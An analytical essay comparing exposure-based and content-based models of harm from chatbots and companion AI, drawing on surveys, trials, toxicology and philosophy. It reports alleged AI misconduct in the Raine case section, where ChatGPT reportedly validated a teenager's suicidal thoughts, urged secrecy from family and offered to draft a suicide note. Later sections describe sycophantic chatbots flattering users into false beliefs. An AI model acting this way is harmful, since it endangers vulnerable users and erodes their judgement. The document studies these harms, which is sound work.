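# Exposure-based and content-based models of harm from conversational AI

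## How people use chatbots and how their safety is managed

Developers can try to make a chatbot safer by limiting what it says or by limiting how long people talk to it. The first approach fits a content-based model of harm, in which particular messages do the damage. Developers already do a good deal of this. They train the system to refuse certain requests, run automatic filters over conversations, and show a crisis line to users who mention suicide. The second approach includes session caps, daily limits and reminders to take a break. It fits an exposure-based model, in which harm grows with the amount of interaction, so months of conversation can harm someone even if no message would trip a filter. Lawmakers have drawn on both models. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that a California law of September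 2026 sets time limits for minors and also requires operators to act on threats of self-harm.

### Assistants, companions and memory

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is software that answers people in ordinary language and takes the earlier turns of the conversation into account. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train these models further on human judgements of their replies, usually in one brief exchange. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, argue that this doesn't match how people use chatbots, because they use them for months and may benefit little over that time from the traits that raters liked.

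Companies offer general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for almost any task, from homework to tax questions. A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or a person uses, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples. By this definition, a general assistant becomes a companion chatbot for anyone who starts confiding in it.

General assistants have also been getting friendlier. Kirk and colleagues put 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model score the replies for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as claimed feelings, self-disclosure and personal investment in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year on a scale of 1 to 10. Which products safety rules should cover is therefore an open question, and companies have a commercial interest in the answer. *Google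 is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies have been trying to write state rules in ways that exempt some of their key products.

A session is one continuous conversation, which ends when the user closes it or walks away. A language model by itself carries nothing over to the next session, but developers can build memory around it. In the trial that Kirk and colleagues ran, a second model summarised each conversation, including facts about the user, their preferences and feelings, and any advice the chatbot had given. The software combined these daily summaries into weekly ones and added them to the chatbot's instructions before the next conversation. When the researchers asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, participants whose chatbot had memory gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for those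 whose chatbot had none. Memory complicates time limits, because a user whose session is cut off tonight can resume at the same point tomorrow.

### How many people use chatbots for company

Many people use AI for company, but more use it for other things. In November 2026, the polling firm Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of young people used AI daily in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, compared with around 35% in Japan and Italy and almost 40% in Brazil. Opinions of AI friends varied even more, with almost half of the Australians who had them rating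 the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles.

Around 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, which limits how many companion users could be isolated in that sense. Even if every young person without such a friendship were a companion user, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users.

The most detailed figures for adults come from the UK, where Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 people before their trial began, matching the sample to the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had used AI at least once for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. These users mostly chose general assistants such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used an AI designed for companionship. A rule that covered only companion apps would miss most of this use. Younger adults were more likely to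 have sought company from AI, and people who used AI heavily overall were 11 times as likely as others to have done so.

The match between the two figures of 33% is mostly coincidence. Gallup asked about companionship and counted advice separately, while the British question included emotional support. The British figure also dates from spring 2025, and its respondents had signed up for a month of conversations with an AI, so they may well be keener on AI than the general public. In the United States, Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) finds that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social ties of some kind to AI. For exposure, the 4% who turn to AI daily probably matter more than any of these headline figures, since "in the past year" includes people who did so only once.

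### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, and that over a few months and thousands of chats it became his closest confidant. They quote exchanges in which they say it validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods, urged him to keep those thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also blame design choices, including persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and availability at any hour. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was saddened by the death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role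 in California Teen's Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's liability was still undecided on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described this and similar suits.

People who favour limits on content point to the messages. If the parents' account is accurate, several of those messages would break any reasonable rule about self-harm, and a refusal at the right moment might have sent Adam to someone who could help. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes the parents' own argument that OpenAI "had the ability to identify and stop dangerous conversations", and that it used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

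People who favour limits on exposure point to how the conversations changed over several months. By the parents' account, they began with geometry and chemistry in September, had widened to include music and martial arts by November, and reached loneliness and grief in late autumn and suicide in December. Much of the early part would pass a filter. According to the complaint, when Adam wrote that he felt lonely and emotionally blank, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings further. The parents object that it never suggested a mental health professional, but a reviewer who saw only that reply might well have approved it. The parents also say that the chatbot drew him away from his family over time, a claim about the whole relationship more than about any one message.

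Limiting use to an hour a day would still have left time for every one of the worst messages. Even a filter that caught all of them would have started to matter only once Adam was already bringing his darkest thoughts to a chatbot. This case cannot show which side is right, because the harmful messages and the months of use came together. Researchers have to compare many people to separate the two.

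### How researchers tell cause from coincidence

In an invented example, researchers want to know whether talking to a companion chatbot every evening makes people lonelier. They run a cohort study, which means they follow people over time without telling them how to behave. They find 100 people who talk to a chatbot every evening and 100 who do not, follow both groups for six months, and then use a questionnaire to count how many are lonely. In the first group 30 people are lonely, and in the second 20 are.

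The chatbot may have had no effect, because break-ups could explain the whole difference in loneliness between the chatters and the others. Suppose that 60 of the 100 chatters had recently been through a break-up, compared with 20 of the 100 others. Suppose also that 40% of people are lonely after a break-up and 15% of everyone else is, whether or not they use a chatbot. Then 30 of the chatters would be lonely (24 with a recent break-up and 6 without), compared with 20 of the others (8 with and 12 without).

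This is called confounding, where a third factor influences both chatbot use and loneliness, so the two go together without one causing the other. Here it arose through self-selection, because people chose whether to chat, and those with a recent break-up chose to more often. Researchers can adjust for break-ups by comparing people who had one only with each other. Within that group, 40% of both chatbot users and non-users are lonely, so the gap disappears. Researchers cannot make this adjustment for a confounder they never asked about, such as shyness.

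This problem is worse in Gallup's survey, which questioned people only once. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gault notes that the researchers say they cannot determine whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI affects people's social lives, or whether other circumstances explain the link. A cohort study that measured loneliness at the start could at least show whether the loneliness or the AI use came first.

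A randomised trial avoids self-selection because the researchers toss a coin to decide which of the 200 people chat every evening. Each group then gets about 40 of the 80 people with a recent break-up and about half of the shy people, even if nobody measured shyness. If the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, each group should end up with about 25 lonely members (40% of 40, plus 15% of 60). A difference between the groups too large to be chance would suggest that the chatbot caused it.

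Researchers often use an odds ratio to measure the size of a gap in a yes-or-no outcome. In the cohort study, the odds of being lonely were 30 to 70 (0.43) among the chatters and 20 to 80 (0.25) among the others. Dividing 0.43 by 0.25 gives an odds ratio of 1.7, where 1 would mean no difference. People often misread this as "1.7 times as likely", but the chatters were only 1.5 times as likely to be lonely (30% versus 20%). The two measures can differ widely when an outcome is common.

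When the outcome is a score, researchers calculate a standardised effect by dividing the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread. If the chatters average 18 points on a loneliness scale, the others average 17, and the SD is 5, the effect is 0.2 SD, which is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatter would be lonelier than about 58% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

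In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned one of five versions of the chatbot, ranging from cold to very warm, with or without memory, and either emotional or political topics. Those with emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those with political ones, by 0.06 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 0.01 to 0.11. Because Kirk and colleagues assigned the topics at random, the topic is the likely cause of the difference. The effect is tiny, less than a third of the one in the invented example.

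Kirk and colleagues' comparison between a month of use and a single session is weaker evidence. At the end, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took a little time. After a month, 44% did so, with an odds ratio of 2.02 compared with people who had had only one session. The researchers describe the month-long users as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but these figures imply a rate of about 28% after one session, which makes them about 1.6 times as likely. A bigger problem is that the two groups came from separate studies. The researchers recruited both from the same pool but did not randomise people between them, and they acknowledge that this rules out a causal interpretation.

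The trial randomised how warm the chatbot was and what people talked about, but not how much they used it, which is the factor that matters in an exposure-based model. Use was also modest, at most three and a half hours of conversation over a full month, while the Raines describe thousands of chats in about seven months.

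## The two models of harm, stated exactly

Writing the content-based and exposure-based models in simple notation shows exactly where they disagree. It also reveals assumptions that people on both sides rarely state, such as whether the order of the messages matters.

### Harm as a sum over messages

In the content-based model, harm comes from particular things a chatbot says. Write h(m) for the harm that a message m does to the user. If the user receives n messages, the total harm H is

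H = h(m₁) + h(m₂) + … + h(mₙ)

Most messages have an h of zero and a few have a large h, so safety means finding and stopping those few. Neither the order of the messages nor the time between them affects the sum. If someone uses the AI daily for three years and no message is harmful, the sum is zero.

A message filter applies this model. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) describes a filter that gives each turn of the conversation a harm score and blocks any turn whose score exceeds a threshold. Developers can filter the user's messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. They can also have the system replace a flagged reply with a safer one.

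Most of the categories that developers and testers use to define unsafe behaviour also fit this model. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) reviewed the published definitions in 17 sets of safety categories. Of the 144 categories clear enough to classify, 104 described the chatbot's output, 25 described the user's intent, and only 15 described the user's condition or the effect on the user. In ten of those 15, the AI was the source of the harm, for instance through emotional dependence, and all ten came from research on children's safety. These counts show which categories companies have named, but not how much weight they give each one.

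A filter limits the harm from any single message but not the total. With a threshold of 0.5, it blocks a message that does 0.9 units of harm but passes a thousand messages that do 0.01 each, which add up to 10. So even if the content-based model is entirely correct, small harms that pass the filter can add up to a large one.

### Harm as a function of time

In the exposure-based model, harm depends on the amount of interaction. If T is the total time a person spends with the chatbot, then

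H = g(T)

where g is some function that rises with T, at least beyond a certain point. What the chatbot says does not appear in the formula. Taken literally, three hours of help with a tax return would do as much harm as three hours of romance, and probably few people believe that. But the formula fits some kinds of harm very well. An hour of chatting at two in the morning costs an hour of sleep, whatever the conversation is about.

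The two formulas can be hard to tell apart in data. Suppose a chatbot sends 60 messages an hour, and each does 0.01 units of harm on average. Summing over messages then gives H = 0.6T, where T is hours of use, so the content-based model also makes harm a function of time. Even a perfect study showing that more use causes more harm would therefore fit both models.

A better test compares people who spend the same time on different content, as the trial by Kirk and colleagues did with emotional and political topics. If only time mattered, the two groups should have had the same emotional health at the end of the month. The tiny difference between them is therefore weak evidence against the pure exposure-based model.

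### Harm that depends on the user's state

A combined model allows the same message to do different amounts of harm at different times. Write s for the user's state, which includes beliefs, mood, tiredness and trust in the chatbot. Then

H = h(m₁, s₁) + h(m₂, s₂) + … + h(mₙ, sₙ)

and each message also changes the state, so that s₂ depends on s₁ and m₁, s₃ depends on s₂ and m₂, and so on. Both simpler models are special cases of this one. If the state makes no difference to h, the formula reduces to the content-based model. If the state is just the number of hours used so far, and the wording of the messages makes no difference, it reduces to the exposure-based model.

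Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, give a stricter version for researchers who run experiments. They define the effect of a message as the difference in outcome between two possible replies at the same point in the same conversation. In their example, a chatbot tells someone that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. This comes across as sincere after a long, respectful exchange, but patronising after a string of dismissive replies. A filter that scores only the sentence gives it the same score in both cases.

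These effects are also hard to measure because users influence what a chatbot says to them. Suppose researchers assign a therapist and an internet troll to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down and the troll provokes it, so they have very different conversations. Comparing people by the messages they received therefore reintroduces self-selection, even in a randomised trial.

What users say also affects what the chatbot says next. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated this feedback loop. The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices an opinion, the chatbot mentions a fact, and the user updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A sycophantic chatbot, one that tells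 people what they want to hear, picks the fact that best supports the opinion the user has just voiced.

With the numbers Chandra and colleagues chose, one fact in favour of the false claim moves an undecided user from 50% to 60% confidence in it. Once such facts outnumber those for the true claim by twelve, the user passes 99% confidence, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral. The twelfth fact is no worse than the first, and the user reaches that threshold because the facts accumulate. These spirals became more common as the chatbot flattered more often, even when it could mention only true facts. The users were simulated and reasoned perfectly, so the results can't show how often real people spiral, but they show that a chatbot can cause this kind of harm without making a false statement.

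A record of the messages contains only half of the inputs to the combined formula. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "trajectory" to mean the whole process: the exchanges, their timing and context, the system's adaptations, and the changes in the user. They note that the interaction history omits how the user interpreted the replies, who else gave advice, and what happened away from the screen.

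Asking users may not fill the gap. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that long-term harm differs in kind from the harm of a single reply, because it can change the feelings people rely on to notice that something is wrong. In the notation above, the user's judgement is part of s. This is a philosophical argument, not a finding, but if it is right, questionnaires will miss some of the most important harm.

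### Four measures of exposure

Total time is only one way to measure exposure. It is the product of three others: the average length of a session, the number of sessions per week, and the number of weeks of use. Very different habits can give the same total. Consider four people who each spend 28 hours with a chatbot:

- one talks to it for an hour every evening for four weeks;
- one talks to it for seven hours every Saturday for four weeks;
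- one checks in for 20 minutes three times a day for four weeks;
- one talks to it for an hour every Sunday for more than six months.

A daily cap of two hours would affect only the person who has long Saturday sessions. That might be the right target if the worry is that chatbots crowd out time with friends. If the worry is habit, the person who checks in three times a day seems more at risk. If the worry is a slow change in beliefs, the Sunday user has had the most time for that change to happen. A claim that exposure is harmful therefore needs to specify how exposure is measured.

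The trial by Kirk and colleagues used short weekday conversations over several weeks, so it can provide some evidence about repeated contact over that period but almost none about long sessions.

### Exposure and intensity

Intensity is how strongly a trait, such as warmth or flattery, shows in the chatbot's replies. It is separate from the amount of exposure, since a user can have a lot of exposure to a cool, formal chatbot or only a little to a gushing one. Terms vary between papers. Kirk and colleagues use "dose" for intensity, while Fresh and Shin use "dosage" for the amount of a trait that builds up over a conversation, such as the number of rude turns. In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, "harmful exposure" means how often harmful content reaches the user, not how long exposure lasts.

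Toxicologists have long had a simple rule for trading intensity against time. If C is the concentration of a gas in the air and t is how long an animal breathes it, then Haber's rule states that

C × t = k

where k is a constant for a given gas and effect. Doubling the concentration halves the time it takes to do the same damage. Witschi (1999), in *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law*, traces the rule to the German chemist Fritz Haber, who used it to compare poison gases in the First World War.

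The rule works when damage adds up without repair. Witschi describes an experiment from the 1940s in which rats ate a dye that causes liver cancer. Tumours appeared after a total of about 1,000 milligrams, whether the rats ate it over 34 days or 350. The rule fails when the body can clear the poison. In early experiments with hydrogen cyanide, two minutes at 500 milligrams per cubic metre killed a cat. Another cat breathed 125 milligrams per cubic metre for three hours and survived, although its C × t was more than 20 times as large. Witschi notes that if the rule held for unlimited periods, prolonged exposure to anything would have no safe limit.

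A more general version is Cⁿ × t = k, where n depends on the chemical. The National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001) cites a study of about 20 chemicals in which n ranged from 0.8 to 3.5. When n is 3.5, doubling the concentration divides the time to death by about 11, so concentration matters far more than time. A short test can also miss slow harm. *Time-to-death approach to reveal chronic and cumulative toxicity of a fungicide* reports harm to honeybees that the standard ten-day test had not revealed.

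This is useful for thinking about chatbots because it raises the question of repair. If a chatbot tells a user each evening that friends are unreliable, but a friend visits each weekend and is kind, the effect may never build up. A user who sees nobody gets no such correction, so 20 minutes a day could add up as the dye did.

The product probably doesn't carry over, even with the exponent. With any n above zero, more intensity always means more effect, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, attachment peaked at moderate relationship-seeking and was lower at the strongest setting.

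### How the shape of the curve sets the limit

People who agree that harm depends on time can still disagree about the right limit, because that depends on the shape of g.

If g is a straight line, every hour does the same harm, so there is no natural place for a cap. Regulators would have to choose one by weighing the harm of an hour against its benefits. A mild measure for everyone might also prevent as much harm as a strict one for heavy users, since 10,000 people who each give up six minutes reduce total use by as much as 1,000 people who each give up an hour.

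If there is a threshold, use is harmless up to some point and harmful beyond it. A cap at the threshold then prevents all the harm and removes no harmless hours. Sleep loss roughly follows this pattern, except that the threshold is a time of day. A user may lose no sleep to an evening conversation until eleven o'clock, and then lose a minute of sleep for every minute it continues.

An inverted U rises and then falls. Suppose a person's benefit from T hours of use a day is 4T − T². The benefit peaks at 4 with two hours of use and returns to zero at four hours. A two-hour cap is ideal for this person, but a one-hour cap reduces the benefit from 4 to 3. Someone else's curve may peak at four hours, in which case a two-hour cap would reduce their benefit.

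The middle of an inverted U is the best place to be if the curve measures well-being, but the worst if it measures something worrying, such as attachment to a chatbot that does the user no good. In the second case, banning only the most extreme personas could backfire by pushing developers towards the moderate warmth that creates the strongest bonds.

Averages can also hide individual thresholds. Suppose each person is harmed only above a certain number of hours of use a day, and these thresholds are spread evenly between zero and five hours. The share of people harmed then rises in a straight line with daily use, from 20% at one hour to 40% at two and 100% at five. A researcher who saw only this line might conclude that no amount of use is safe, even though each person has a safe amount.

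### Four users, one filter and one cap

Four hypothetical users show what two kinds of safeguard can do. A content filter blocks any message whose harm exceeds a threshold, and a time cap ends all use after two hours in a day.

| User | What happens | Message filter | Two-hour daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gets one dangerous instruction in a ten-minute session | Catches it | Misses it |
| B | Spends three hours a day on harmless role-play and loses 90 minutes of sleep | Misses it | Catches part of it |
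| C | Spends 20 minutes a day with replies that each mildly confirm that friends cannot be trusted | Misses it | Misses it |
| D | Is housebound and benefits from three hours a day | Rightly leaves D alone | Wrongly takes away an hour a day |

A is the case that the content-based model describes best. A time cap would have to be shorter than ten minutes to make any difference, and even then the instruction might come before the cap was reached.

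For B, the sum over messages is zero and all the harm comes from the hours. The cap removes one hour of use, so it can directly restore at most 60 of the 90 lost minutes, and it may restore none. Suppose B usually talks from 10 p.m. to 1 a.m. and the allowance resets at midnight. The hour after midnight uses half of the day's allowance, so the cap cuts B off at 11 that evening. If B waits up until midnight to start again, the cap removes an hour of role-play but doesn't reduce the sleep loss. A limit on late-night use would suit B much better than a limit on total use.

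C is the hardest of the four. At ten replies a day, C receives 1,800 mild confirmations over six months and 60 hours of use. B reaches 60 hours in 20 days. Then a friend invites C to a birthday party, and the chatbot replies that it is fine to stay at home. This would be good advice for someone with a cold, but C may lose the friend by following it. Li and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant keeps reassuring someone who asks whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted. They call it an illustration, not evidence that this happens in every system.

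Human reviewers could miss C as well. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and experts reviewed excerpts from real conversations between young people and AI companions. Experts looked for patterns over time, but parents tended to flag a conversation when they saw a single worrying element, and C's conversations contain none. Lowering the filter's threshold enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary sympathy, because "that sounds hurtful" is often the right thing to say.

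D spends as long with the chatbot as B does, so no rule based on daily minutes alone can restrict B without restricting D. They differ in what the time replaces, which is sleep for B but may be an empty afternoon for D. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on earlier research that distinguishes problematic use from frequent use by bad consequences, loss of control and displacement of valued activities.

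Using both safeguards together would catch A and perhaps part of B's problem, miss C, and take an hour a day from D. Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on how many real users resemble each of the four, which no formula can determine. Doing better would require information about users, such as whether they are sleeping less or seeing fewer people. That information is sensitive, and Li and colleagues warn that a safety measure that collects it can create a new risk.

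### Memory, notifications and persona

Some of the most important design choices affect what a chatbot says or how much people use it, but are not themselves messages or minutes of use. A notification that reads "I was thinking about you" would pass any content filter and takes a second to read, but it may start a 40-minute session that would not otherwise have happened. If it arrives every day, it raises the frequency of use for months. A persona, the character a chatbot presents, affects the intensity of every reply and may also keep people talking for longer. Memory lets a reply today build on something the user confided in March.

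In the notation above, these features affect both which messages the user receives and how large T becomes. Fresh and Shin call much of this the chatbot's policy, meaning the rule that turns the conversation so far into the next reply. The policy covers the chatbot's instructions and settings as well as its training. Researchers can randomly assign people to different policies, which makes the average effect of a policy much easier to measure than the effect of a message in mid-conversation, but the result combines the effects of everything the policy changes. If a warmer chatbot makes people lonelier, the cause might be the warmth or the longer conversations that the warmth encourages.

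The evidence on memory is mixed. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They conclude that the relationship feels mutual to users because the chatbot's memory gives them a sense of a shared past, its replies respond to what they have just said, and somebody seems to be there. But in a randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the chatbot memory had mostly no effect, though it made people see the AI as slightly more like a friend. A warm persona made people feel that the chatbot was tailored to them even when it had no memory.

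The trial is stronger evidence about cause, but both results may be right. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so they heard from people who cared a great deal about the relationship. Kirk and colleagues studied ordinary adults for four weeks. Memory could have a large effect on a few people over a year even if it has little effect on most people in a month.

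*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, lists several proposed safeguards that directly change the design of companion chatbots. They include limits on invented personal histories, check-ins that prompt users to reflect, natural stopping points, and encouragement to reconnect with other people. These could help where the filter and the cap both fail. A stopping point at 11 p.m. might help B sleep without taking away D's afternoons. A chatbot that sometimes asked C how a friend might see things could interrupt the pattern without refusing to talk.

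## Harm without a harmful message

A user who hears for 20 minutes a day that friends can't be trusted may end up alone, although neither a message filter nor a two-hour cap would ever have stepped in. The general argument behind cases like this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each reply is acceptable on its own.
2. The series of replies leaves the user worse off.
3. A filter that scores replies one at a time cannot detect the effect of the series.
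4. So a chatbot whose replies all pass the filter may still be unsafe for sustained use.

Replies with no harmful content are not enough to show that months of use are safe, though this doesn't imply that such use is harmful. The premises need to hold only for some users to support this conclusion. A case for restricting chatbots would need much more, including rough estimates of how often the harm occurs and how severe it is.

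### Trajectory neglect

Li and colleagues argue that safety work underestimates harms that depend on a history of use because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this mistake trajectory neglect. In their example, an assistant repeatedly reassures a user after a disagreement. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and tailor its reassurance to them. Li and colleagues think the important question is whether the exchanges encourage reflection or gradually make other explanations harder to consider, which a reviewer can't judge from one reply.

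Li and colleagues also explain why such harms get little attention. Anyone can copy a dangerous answer and send it to an engineer, but there is no single message to send when someone slowly loses confidence in their friends. The cause is also hard to establish, since the person may have been isolated before using the chatbot. Li and colleagues say that these difficulties are not evidence that the harm is absent. That's true, but the same difficulties make the thesis hard to refute, because its supporters can blame any failure to find harm on poor measurement.

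People who use exposure-based models can best avoid mistaking heavy use for harm by remembering that a long interaction is not harmful in itself. Repetition is also how people learn, and a regular user may become more confident or less lonely. Anyone who alleges harm therefore has to name a bad outcome and examine its link to the use of AI, because 300 hours of conversation don't establish harm on their own.

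*Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for well-being, also notes that the families of people harmed describe weeks of growing reliance, lost sleep and withdrawal, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two suicides that followed weeks or months of intensive use, but accepts that such accounts do not establish the cause.

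### Single-turn, multi-turn and long-term harm

Ifländer and colleagues sort emotional harms by how long they take to develop. A single-turn harm comes from one wrongful reply, such as a bad response to someone in a crisis. A multi-turn harm comes from prolonged exposure to some type of content, even though a reviewer might not object to any single output. A long-term harm changes the person's expectations and emotional judgement, often without their noticing. For example, someone who gets used to an AI companion that never takes offence may start to find ordinary friends difficult.

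The line between multi-turn and long-term harm is blurry, and the table that summarises the scheme puts them in the same column. The main example also fits the argument poorly. It concerns a teenager who died by suicide after a recommendation system had shown them more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content. Ifländer and colleagues may be right that no single recommendation harmed the teenager, but a filter for self-harm content would presumably have blocked much of this material. The argument needs cases in which the individual items would pass such a filter.

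A more useful part of the scheme covers who gets hurt. If a user skips a friend's birthday party on a chatbot's advice and the friendship ends, the friend loses it too, without ever having used the chatbot. A survey of users' well-being would miss the friend's loss.

### Can every reply be acceptable?

The clearest evidence comes from an arithmetic experiment. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had supplied with the correct solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. The assisted group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the group that had worked alone, and skipped more of them.

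Part of that gap is probably an artefact of how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the AI could pass this test by asking it for answers. In all, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the assistant. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened everyone with a short unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

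Even a six-point difference is notable because the assistant had the right answers available. People who got an answer probably missed the practice of working it out. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This comparison is weaker because people chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on the opening test.

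So a series of acceptable replies can leave someone worse at a task. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and people attempted the final problems immediately afterward, so the loss may have been brief. The researchers also didn't vary the number of answers people received, so their results can't show whether the loss grew with each answer.

The simulations by Chandra and colleagues raise a different problem, because whether a reply is acceptable depends on the rule used to judge it. Replies that contain only selected true facts would all satisfy a fact-checker, but many would fail a rule that required a balanced picture. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. This knowledge made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them. Among these users, a chatbot that could state only true facts caused spirals more often than one that could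 invent facts, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

In real cases that ended badly, many of the replies would probably have broken any sensible rule. Ifländer and colleagues cite an analysis of chats with users who had suffered bad outcomes. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages and facilitated violence in a third of the conversations that involved violent thoughts. As in the Raine case, long use and bad messages occurred together. Wholly acceptable replies can clearly cause harm, but such cases are much harder to find than one might expect from the argument.

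### Steps too small to notice

A series of replies can make a noticeable difference even if no single reply does, as two thought experiments from philosophy show.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn perceptibly worsens the victim's pain, but together the turns cause severe pain. If imperceptible effects could never make an act wrong, no torturer would have done anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd. In a second case, each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that people should ask whether an act is one of a set of acts that together harm others.

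The original version is like one chatbot sending a thousand replies to one user. A company responsible for all the replies can't defend each one separately. The changed version is more like a user whose chatbot, video feed and group chat all push them slightly in the same direction. Each company's records would then contain at most a small part of the cause.

In Parfit's thought experiment of the Harmless Torturers, each turn of a switch makes a victim's pain imperceptibly worse, and Parfit stipulates that the turns add up to severe pain. The effects of a chatbot's replies might add up too, but they might also fade, cancel out or be absent altogether, and only evidence about people can settle which. The thought experiment shows that individually harmless acts can be harmful together, but it gives no reason to think that any particular chatbot's replies are.

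Unlike Parfit's victims, chatbot users choose to carry on, usually because they enjoy it. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994) is closer to their situation. Someone wears a device that passes an electric current through the body and has settings from 0 to 1,000. Once a week, the wearer may move it up by one setting in return for $10,000, but may never move it back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so each increase seems worth taking for the money. At setting 1,000, however, the wearer would be in so much pain that they would gladly return all $10 million to go back to zero.

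Another five minutes with a chatbot is pleasant and never ruins a night's sleep by itself, but enough of them can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a similar case, in which someone surfs the web when they should be writing an important memo. One more second of surfing will never stop them from finishing, but enough of those seconds will.

The standard advice is to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this doesn't explain what goes wrong, because a person who never made a plan and drifted all the way to 1,000 has clearly made a mistake without breaking any plan. White instead judges each choice by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the outset. White also discusses the view of the philosophers Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman that a whole pattern can be irrational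 even if no step in it is.

Quinn's case suggests that a common complaint about time limits, that nothing special happens at minute 60, is weak. Nothing special happens at setting 300 either, but it may be sensible to stop around there, and never stopping is a disaster.

Quinn's self-torturer is an imperfect comparison for a chatbot user. A chatbot user can take a month off and may recover, while the self-torturer can never turn the dial back. But the self-torturer can try every setting each week before deciding, whereas nobody can sample what they will be like after another year of talking to a companion chatbot.

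### Three weeks of flattery

The best evidence that a series of ordinary replies can affect people's relationships comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week randomised trial with 1,364 participants. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with one of three chatbots, which either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A control group had no chatbot. The three chatbots were designed to have the same tone and format and to keep no memory of earlier conversations.

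People who used the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, a small effect of 0.20 SD. Flattery seems to have lowered their satisfaction, but they did not spend any less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was lower because the affirming chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as the humans in their lives did.

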